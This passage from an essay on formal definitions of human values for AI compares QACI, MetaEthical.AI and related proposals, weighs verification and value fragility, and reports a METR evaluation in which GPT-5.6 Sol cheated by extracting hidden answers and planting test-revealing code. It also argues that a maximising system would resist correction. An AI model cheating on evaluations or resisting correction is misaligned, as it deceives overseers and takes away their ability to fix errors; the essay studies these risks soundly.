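1. Somebody stores a file containing a question on a computer before the AI system starts.
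2. Consider every universe that a computer could in principle simulate, and find the places in them where this file occurs. Give more weight to simpler universes and simpler ways of finding the file.
3. Replace the file with another question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI system's actions. Follow the altered universe forward until it contains a signed answer.
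4. Read the answer as mathematics. It should give each possible action a score, and the AI system tries to choose an action with a high score.

Attackers in some of these universes might plant copies of the file to supply their own answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favouring the matching states closest in time, but they do not prove that the defence works.

Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they do not supply the function that signs answers. They require that it take too much computation for the AI system to compute by any trick, yet little enough for people to compute outside the system, and they suggest that it might need a quantum computer. They also offer a possible definition of the rule for combining scores, but say they are unsure about it. The published comments deal mostly with notation.

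| | MetaEthical.AI | Christiano's definition | QACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement counts | All adult humans | One person | Whoever would have answered the question |
| How the definition reaches values | Through each person's own standards | Through long reflection by a simulated person | Through an answer to a substituted question |
| Length | A setlX program and an outline of about 4,800 words | One blog post | One long blog post |
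| Main obstacle to running it | Complete brain models and a search through all decision algorithms | Centuries of simulated thought | A search through every computable universe |

Supporters do not regard the obstacles in the last row as fatal. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of QACI and similar plans, argues that an AI system could reason about what the definition leads to without computing it, much as mathematicians cannot list the primes below an enormous number N but know that there are roughly N divided by its natural logarithm. They trust this estimate because they have a proof and can count the primes in many small cases. The paper also accepts that if the definition misses people's values, the AI system will pursue whatever else it describes.

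### Why even small trials are hard

The only part of the MetaEthical.AI program that Ku knew to be uncomputable was its use of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. MetaEthical.AI uses this to measure how well an algorithm compresses a brain's behaviour.

No program can calculate this length for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would need far fewer than a million bits, perhaps a few thousand, but by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string. The first program therefore cannot exist.

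Ku suggests replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a finite approximation. One could, for example, run a time-limited search for short programs and use the shortest one found. But the approximation may change the result. If two decision algorithms have true lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 bits, and the search finds a good program only for the second, the definition will attribute the wrong beliefs and preferences to the brain.

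The rest of the program should be computable in principle, though Ku describes its complexity as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential". For example, a brain made of *n* parts that are each either on or off has 2ⁿ possible states. A program that tries every way of translating those brain states into two decision states, "wants food" and "does not want food", would have to try 2 to the power of 2ⁿ translations, because each brain state can go into either group.

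| Parts in the brain | Brain states | Possible translations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

These figures show that Ku cannot simply try the definition on steadily larger brains, and a human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells. Trying it on a ten-part brain might still be possible, because a cleverer search could rule out many translations at once.

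### What Ku and outside readers have checked

Writing the code served as a check, because it often showed Ku that a component which had seemed easy to define needed more philosophical work. These gaps became rarer until Ku found none. The team that made Arm's processor specification executable had a similar experience when it replaced comments with code.

Ku then wrote automated tests, which covered about 42 per cent of the procedures by late 2019 and revealed more bugs. Most were minor, in that a sympathetic programmer could probably have worked out what Ku meant. Ku thought many bugs probably remained in the untested parts but expected them to be minor too.

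That expectation has limited support, because Ku had mostly tested the easier procedures on simple cases. SetlX checks types only while a program runs, so an untested procedure may contain even elementary mistakes, such as treating a number as a set.

A bug that a person could easily correct can also have serious consequences. A sympathetic programmer would notice a reversed inequality at once, but if it were in the code that weights Ann's possible futures, the definition would favour the most distorted ones, and a system proved to pursue the definition as written would do the same.

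Ku worked alone and asked for more people to look at the code. Ku answered questions about the project at a working group on AI and philosophy at Berkeley in December 2019, and gave a talk in 2021 at which Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked questions. Several people also commented on it online.

One reader liked the aim but thought the assumptions made the approach unworkable in practice, though it might serve as an ideal. This reader did not yet understand the definition well enough to evaluate it. Another expected some functions in the code to require calculations that nobody knows how to do, such as deriving a brain's rational values. When Ku asked for a specific function, the reader quoted two comments from the top of the code and asked whether they assumed complete simulations of human brains. Ku confirmed that they more or less did. A third reader thought the design could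 conceivably solve the problem of making AI friendly to humans.

None of these readers reported checking the code line by line. The reader who spotted the missing treatment of gambles was responding to the English outline, and the fault was in the basic form of the preferences. It is a little worrying that someone could find such an important fault by reading a summary, but it also shows that a short plain-language description can be useful to people who will never read the code.

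#### Doubts about the metaethics

One reader preferred Christiano's definition because it takes fewer positions on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The reader was not convinced by the positions Ku takes. The reader also suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on competition for status, which may make some people want to protect their views from further reflection.

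Ku answered that status-seeking is a distortion the definition is meant to filter out, and that it is a bigger problem for Christiano's proposal. A simulation of a whole person includes the person's biases, and centuries in a strange environment might make them worse or turn the person into somebody else. Ku also argued that relying on one person's judgement is risky because even history's most virtuous people look morally flawed in hindsight.

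Ku's point about Christiano's definition is a good one, but the reply does not remove the reader's doubt. The filter works only if the definition is right about which standards are a person's own and what it means to follow them. A person might sincerely hold, as a higher-order standard, that their views should be protected from reflection, and Ku's definition would then give that standard weight. Christiano's definition leaves such questions to the simulated person, who may answer them badly, whereas Ku answers some of them in the code.

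Ku accepted that a program with a built-in metaethical theory might be brittle. To address this, Ku proposed checking whether the theory matches what people mean by "ought" and, ideally, building in a theory that can correct itself. Ku would also test the system on unrelated philosophical problems and make it show its reasoning. These are plans for validation. The check on "ought" would rely partly on Ku's own theory of meaning, so an error in that theory could affect both the definition and the check.

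### Checking the definition part by part

People can check some parts of Ku's definition much more thoroughly than others. The table shows how the methods that have worked for other specifications apply to this definition.

| Part | What people can run or test | What people could try to prove | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of the world and brains | Small causal models with known results | That the generated causal model matches the original rules | A complete model of a real brain or the world |
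| Choice of decision algorithm | Simulated agents with known values | That renaming the brain's states does not change the result | The exact complexity measure and the full search for a human brain |
| Meaning of symbols | Agents with a few sensors in a simple world | That two descriptions with the same logical content get the same meaning | An agreed meaning for words such as "fairness" |
| Rational values | Simple agents with one or two higher-order standards | That an agent whose standards endorse its current values keeps them | All possible futures of a person |
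| Compromise between people | Small groups whose preferences someone has written down | That if everybody prefers one outcome, the compromise does too | Agreement on what makes a compromise fair |

The last step is the easiest to examine because people can work out its results by hand for small sets of preferences and prove theorems about it without any model of a brain. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more outcomes can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable. Two of these conditions are that no one person dictates the result and that the comparison of X with Y depends only on how people rank X and Y. The example in which splitting Z moved Y ahead of X violates the second. So if people cannot prove that a rule has a desirable property, the rule may be wrong, or it may be that no rule could have satisfied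 everything they wanted.

People can test the choice of decision algorithm by building an artificial agent, recording what they designed it to value and checking whether the program recovers those values. This could expose gross mistakes. But designers usually give such agents clear preferences and separate their beliefs neatly from their goals. Success with such agents would be weak evidence about people, because real brains are messy. Ku abandoned the first method of deriving rational values for that reason.

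Every step is worth checking for vacuity. If no decision algorithm matches a brain's causal structure exactly, the program has nothing to choose from, and if two score equally well, it needs a tie-breaking rule. Someone could prove that a small example brain has exactly one best algorithm. Extending the proof to human brains would be much harder, since nobody has a complete model of one.

The assumption of unlimited computation needs attention for a similar reason. A theorem that an AI system maximises Ku's utility function provided that it has unlimited computing power is vacuous in practice, because no real run of the system satisfies that condition. Ku expects a practical version to use approximations based on ordinary data about people, and argues that the system still needs an accurate concept of what it is approximating. That is reasonable, but a useful theorem would have to limit how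 far the approximation can depart from the definition, and proving such a limit is a separate problem.

The 4,800-word outline is short enough for readers to review, but it is weaker as a check on the code because Ku wrote both. Ku knew the intended meaning throughout, whereas claimcheck hides it from the model that translates. It would be more informative to have someone describe the code without seeing the outline, and then compare that description with the outline.

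People could also check how much of the definition Ku's tests cover. They have no verified AI system to alter, but they could reverse an inequality or delete a clause in the definition and run the tests again. If the tests still passed, people would know that the tests do not cover the part they changed.

### No AI system to compare with the definition

The seL4 team had two descriptions of its kernel to compare, and Arm had a simulator of its processors. Ku's code defines a goal, but nobody has built an AI system that is supposed to satisfy it, so people can't find errors by comparing a system's behavior with the definition.

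The three existing definitions of human values are poor substitutes for one another, and nobody can run any of them on a real person to see whether the results agree. Even if someone could, a disagreement might not reveal a mistake. Unlike two programmers implementing the same manual, who are supposed to get the same result, Ku and Christiano deliberately differ on how much of a person's ordinary psychology should count.

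Somebody could still write a second version of Ku's definition from the outline, in another programming language, and compare the two on small artificial agents. This would find coding mistakes and unclear passages. But both versions would use the outline's philosophical theory, so comparing them would not reveal errors in that theory.

### No agreed reference for the right answer

When a compiler specification and a processor disagree, people can consult the processor's manual or ask its architects. Nobody has written a comparable account of human values, and no person or group has the authority to settle disputes about what they are.

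Supporters of formal definitions are unsure whether there is a single set of human values to define. In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, its author gave a 60 per cent chance that nearly everyone would come to share almost the same values if they were rational enough. A critic replied that a person's values may depend on circumstances, and might be different if that person had great power. Ku does not expect all agents to share the same moral standards, but expects humans to have a lot in common because of their shared evolution.

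Ku's approach also limits the use of strong moral intuitions as test cases, such as rejecting any definition that contradicts "torturing people for fun is wrong". Ku gives a person's present moral views little weight unless the person's deeper standards endorse them, because the definition is supposed to be able to correct mistaken views. When a sorting program returns an empty list for a nonempty input, everybody knows that something is wrong. But if a future version of Ku's definition implied that people should give most of their income to strangers, some people would see a bug and others a moral discovery, and they would have no reference to settle the disagreement.

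## Whether the record counts against trusting a formal definition of values

People rely on many specifications that nobody has shown to be complete, so the lack of an agreed account of human values does not settle whether anyone should trust a formal definition of them. The case against trusting one combines that lack with the record of verified software:

1. A proof that a system meets its specification moves people's trust from the program to the specification.
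2. Experts have written specifications that contained errors, and people found those errors mainly by running, comparing and using systems.
3. A long formal definition of values allows little of this.
4. If a capable AI system pursued the definition, a small error in it could be very costly.
5. People might be unable to correct the error afterwards.

Therefore a proof that an AI system pursues the definition does not by itself justify trusting the system. The first three premises are nearly enough to establish this, because such a proof is no evidence that the definition is right. The other two premises concern the stakes, which affect how strong the remaining evidence would have to be.

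### A proof moves trust to the specification

Luke Muehlhauser argued for the first premise in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how to build advanced AI systems that would be good for people, a property it called friendliness. Muehlhauser wrote that nobody can be certain that a system is "provably friendly", because the formal definition of friendliness may leave out something people care about and the proof may contain a mistake.

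Proof assistants have made mistaken proofs much less of a worry. Muehlhauser's example of a mistaken proof was a four-page argument, written for human readers, that a digital signature scheme was secure. Other researchers broke the scheme two years later. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step, but it could not have checked whether the definition of security was right. Muehlhauser expected friendliness to be harder to define than security because defining it takes a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at.

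He also described an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The owner publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a sender encrypts a message m as the remainder of m² on division by n. Rabin proved that an efficient method of decrypting messages without the primes would also be an efficient way to find them, which is thought to be very hard if n is large. The theorem is true. But Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who can get the owner to decrypt a chosen message has a much easier task. With n = 77, the attack works like this:

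1. The attacker picks 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 on division by 77, so the attacker sends the owner 23.
2. The squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave 23. The owner cannot tell which number the attacker picked, and returns 45.
3. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 and gets 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

If the owner had returned 10 or 67, the attacker would have learned nothing and could have tried again. The same calculation appears in the proof of Rabin's theorem, so the argument that the system is secure also provides a method for breaking it. The false assumption was that an attacker could only eavesdrop on messages.

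Assumptions about nature could fail too. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a safety proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

Trusting a specification instead of a program is useful if the specification is easier to judge, as it was for people reviewing seL4. A formal definition of values may be harder to judge than the system that pursues it, since people can at least watch what the system does.

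### How people found errors in the past

The record supports the claim that experts make mistakes in specifications more strongly than the claim about how those mistakes are found. Many corrections, including those to seL4's specifications and some of those to Arm's, came from proof work. Proof work, like running a server under bad conditions, compares the specification with something written or built separately. The second claim is therefore more accurate if it says that mistakes are found through comparison in general. That version counts somewhat less against trusting a value definition, because people can still compare the definition with consequences they are sure of.

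Supporters of verification can point out that verified systems are far more reliable than others, even when their specifications contain errors. The tests of CompCert and the search for protocol bugs both support this, though people also had long experience with compilers and replicated servers, which they lack with formal definitions of values. The greater reliability is a good reason to want proofs, but it is consistent with the conclusion that a proof is not enough. Muehlhauser held both views. He wrote of an AI system, "If we prove it correct, it might work", and thought that one without a proof would certainly fail.

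### Short definitions that point to people's values

A careful reader can get through Ku's outline in an afternoon, so length is not the main obstacle to checking a value definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI system would need a lot of information in its preferences to do the right thing without looking further at humans. He rules out only simple solutions that are also "non-meta", so a short definition could still work if it pointed to people and how to learn their values.

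A will can similarly describe heirs instead of naming them, leaving an estate "in equal shares to my grandchildren alive at my death". The phrase is shorter than a list of names and stays accurate if the family grows. However, one unclear word can affect several people at once. If two of six grandchildren are adopted and the law does not count adopted grandchildren, those two may get nothing. The writer can guard against this by listing the grandchildren alive today and checking which of them the phrase covers.

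Nobody can make such a list for a value definition, because nobody can compute the values it picks out. A short definition has fewer places for an error, but each part matters more. The definition also relies on large assumptions about its environment, such as a complete and accurate model of a person's brain. So the objection weakens the claim that nobody can read the definition, but people still can't run it and check the result.

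### Reflection that might repair mistakes

Some definitions include idealised reflection, in which a simulated person or an improved version of somebody's values determines what is right. This process might repair mistakes in the values it starts from, much as an old method for finding the square root of 2 corrects an inaccurate first guess. The method starts with a guess x, replaces it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeats.

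| Rule | First guess | Next two guesses | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of x and 2/x | 1 | 1.5, 1.417 | 1.414 |
| Average of x and 2/x | 10 | 5.1, 2.746 | 1.414 |
| Average of x and 2/x | −1 | −1.5, −1.417 | −1.414 |
| Average of x and 3/x | 1 | 2, 1.75 | 1.732 |

The correct rule corrects even a very bad first guess if the guess is positive, while a negative guess leads to the negative root. If one digit in the rule is wrong, the guesses converge just as smoothly on the square root of 3, and a better first guess would not help.

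In a formal definition of values, reflection can repair some errors in the starting values, but not an error in the rules for reflection. If a program returns 1.732 as the square root of 2, anyone can square the answer and see that it is wrong, but no similar test exists for the result of centuries of simulated thought. Still, if the reflection step can correct many starting points, reviewers should spend most of their time on that step.

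### How costly a small error could be

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future can lose almost all its worth because one part of human values is missing. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another might seek the feeling of having made a discovery without discovering anything. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

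Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, states more generally that under extreme optimisation, slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions. A toy calculation shows what this depends on. A system divides 100 units of resources between comfort and novelty. People need both, so the true value of the result is comfort multiplied by novelty. The system maximises value according to the definition it was given.

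| What the definition counts | Comfort | Novelty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort × novelty, which is correct | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Comfort × novelty², which gives novelty too much weight | 33 | 67 | 2,222 |
| Comfort only, but producing two units of it takes one unit of novelty | 67 | 33 | 2,222 |
| Comfort only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Giving novelty the wrong weight reduces the true value by about 11 per cent, while leaving novelty out can reduce it to zero. The loss from leaving it out depends on how powerful the system is. If the system starts from equal shares, the true value is still 2,400 when it can move only 10 units but falls to 900 when it can move 40.

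Critics have found weak points in the fragility argument. The essay *On the fragility of values* argues that a system maximising the sum of the right values and some wrong ones could still produce a good world, given an assumption about the resources needed to satisfy the right ones. It concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, but fragile in their initial definition. One commenter objects that people may get plenty of something that nobody maximises, just as modern economies produce a lot of carbon dioxide as a by-product. The third row of the table shows a similar case, in which leaving out either comfort or novelty would do no harm if each could replace the other.

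The argument may also lead to too strong a conclusion. Any two people's values differ at least slightly, so if every slight difference were disastrous under extreme optimisation, optimising for a perfect definition of one person's values would be disastrous for everyone else. That could mean that values are less fragile than claimed, or that no single person's values should guide a very powerful system.

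Known specification errors in verified software mostly did no harm, but this does not show that errors in a value definition would be harmless too. IronFleet's programmers chose to do more than their specification required, whereas a system that maximises a definition has no reason to supply a value that the definition leaves out.

#### A test that depended on how to count cheating

In a June 2026 evaluation, a capable AI system exploited the gap between a score and the task it was meant to measure. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses such results to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half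 the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that a task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

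| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's work was the same in all three cases. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Other evidence led METR to believe the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

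The example only partly supports the fourth premise. It shows that a capable model can find gaps in a target and that one rule about what counts as success can change a result enormously. But the cheating distorted a measurement, which is very different from a catastrophe, and METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat. METR could identify cheating because people knew what an honest solution looked like. If an AI system found a surprising way to satisfy a value definition, people might disagree about whether it had exploited an error.

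### Whether people could correct the error

A system that maximises a definition uses it to evaluate every plan, including a plan to replace the definition. Suppose the system predicts a score of 100 if people leave it alone, but only 20 if they replace the definition with a better one. Both scores come from the old definition, so the system has a reason to prevent the change. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in reply to people who expect a superintelligent system to notice that its values are wrong and rewrite them. The system would evaluate the rewrite using its existing values, which would give it no reason to change them.

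This argument applies to a system that maximises its definition without restriction and has enough power to resist correction. Developers could try to build a different kind of system, for example by trying to prove that it stops whenever an authorised person tells it to. That property is much shorter to state than a definition of values, and people can test it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* treats "error-tolerant agent designs" as a research topic alongside the specification of values.

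However, the two goals conflict if stopping sometimes lowers the score, so no proof can show both that the system always obeys a stop command and that it always maximises the definition. Developers would have to give the stop command priority, and the definition would no longer be the system's unrestricted final goal. People would also have to recognise an error before they could use the command to limit the damage. The fifth premise therefore holds only for some designs, which is a reason to avoid those designs.

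### Proofs of narrower safety specifications

Leading supporters of proofs for AI safety don't propose to start with a complete definition of human values. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they follow certain rules. People would still choose the rules, with help from AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest working on easier rules before "don't drive humanity extinct", such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

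They call that rule quite easy to specify, which seems optimistic. A thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so somebody has to decide whether the rule should exclude the thief and, if so, how. But people have experience with break-ins and can test the system and change the rule.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it. This is right for a finite, completely described system. But the same AI system might also find something harmful that the property permits, so their argument for proofs is also a reason to worry about specifications. At the highest level of their scheme, a rule about other rules might encode basic human values, which brings back the problem of specifying those values correctly. They do propose procedures for updating rules as conditions change.

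#### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier gives a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model thus contains the environment assumptions, and the safety specification is the required property. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, which includes these levels:

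| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 2 | Rules in plain language, which an AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI systems write and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

The scale ranks each kind of specification by how much safety it would provide if it succeeded, so a complete account of human values comes first. The order could change if the scale also included the chance of a serious error, since people are much more likely to get a limited rule right than a complete account of values.

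Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the argument about harmful errors. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a system optimises strongly. They also require specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and has no reason to optimise further. In the toy example, a rule requiring at least 60 units of comfort would leave 40 units that people could use for novelty, but it would not stop the system from using them for something harmful.

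Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the hard part is modelling the world, which proofs do not help with. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson expects similar trouble with threats from AI. He argues that proving a virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over several years, whereas in 2022 the leading simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell.

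One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the proposal was for machines that cannot make certain known pathogens, not for a test of every possible sequence. Martinez Suñe objected that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because a safety specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Both replies are fair, although Tegmark and Omohundro had made stronger claims.

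Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answered at greater length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To rule out dangerous viruses, one could check whether any of a virus's proteins might help it enter human cells. This rule is deliberately too strict and would also exclude some useful gene therapies, but a virus that destroyed wheat might still pass.

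Ammann concedes that the approach does not try to specify human preferences as a whole. She also does not think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal account of safety. She expects it to be more useful for power grids, supply chains and secure software.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. In a reply to Ammann, he complained that supporters say the approach suits closed, well-understood domains when defending its feasibility, but call it necessary for near-future AI when defending its importance. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter answered that the paper had appeared less than a year earlier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work in this area, following a proposal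 by Dalrymple (2023). In August 2026, the agency moved the topic into a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This criticism is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Monitoring can reveal errors in the model early enough to switch to a backup.

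These disagreements are mostly about whether people can specify and model narrow domains well enough. Neither side offers evidence that anyone could do this for human values as a whole.

### Learned and plain-language targets

Anyone who rejects formal value definitions still has to give AI systems another target, which can also be wrong. One option is reward learning, in which an AI system infers a scoring function from people's choices or ratings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different functions. The learned function also depends heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences, and people usually can't read it.

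Plain-language instructions are easy to read, but people can't see exactly how a model will apply them. Dickson notes that a real photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so "do not spread misinformation" leaves a lot to interpretation. Ammann makes a similar point about Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with a written list of principles. She argues that the effect of those principles on the model's behaviour is unclear, whereas a formal specification is explicit and open to inspection.

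| | Formal value definition | Learned target | Plain-language instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read it? | Yes, with training | Usually not | Yes |
| Is its meaning exact? | Yes | Yes, but hard to understand | No |
| Can people try it on real cases? | Only small parts | Yes | Yes |
| Can people revise it after a failure? | Yes, if the system allows it | Yes, by training again | Yes, by rewriting or training again |

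The main advantage of the other two targets is that people can try them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing before release can therefore miss a lot, but use can quickly expose mistakes that people can then fix.

Trials are less informative if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to hide it. Learned and plain-language targets therefore have a real advantage for current systems, but that advantage may shrink as systems become more capable.

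### Uses that survive the argument

The argument counts most strongly against using a value definition as the unrestricted final goal of a powerful AI system. A proof would then guarantee that the system follows any errors in the definition as faithfully as the rest of it. People would need strong independent evidence that the definition is right, and no existing definition has that. Tests on small artificial agents, proofs of expected consequences and independent reviews could all add some evidence, and the argument doesn't show that strong evidence is impossible.

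A formal definition of values could be safer if used for advice. A city council could ask what the definition implies about how to divide a health budget, then make its own decision. If the advice were bad, the council could reject it and report the problem. Any practical use would require a computable approximation, which nobody has yet built for a real population.

An adviser could still do harm if it pursued the definition through other people, by choosing its answers for their effect on the council. Ammann suggests limiting this influence by requiring a proof that a proposed answer is the only correct one, so the AI system can only give that answer or decline. This could work for a well-defined engineering problem, but for a budget it would require proving that the definition allows only one answer, which seems infeasible when nobody can compute the definition's results.

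The definition needs the least accuracy when it is used as a cross-check, because it only has to catch an occasional mistake that the other checks missed. Suppose people and a learned model have approved 1,000 plans, and an approximation of the definition rejects 30 of them. Reviewers can examine those 30 and decide whether the plans or the definition should change. The definition's approval of the other 970 would be weak evidence that they were good, especially if the same people wrote the definition and trained the model.

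Developers would also have to keep such a check out of training. If they rewarded an AI system for producing plans that passed it, the system could learn to satisfy the definition in whatever way was easiest, as Yan and colleagues' models did with the verifier.
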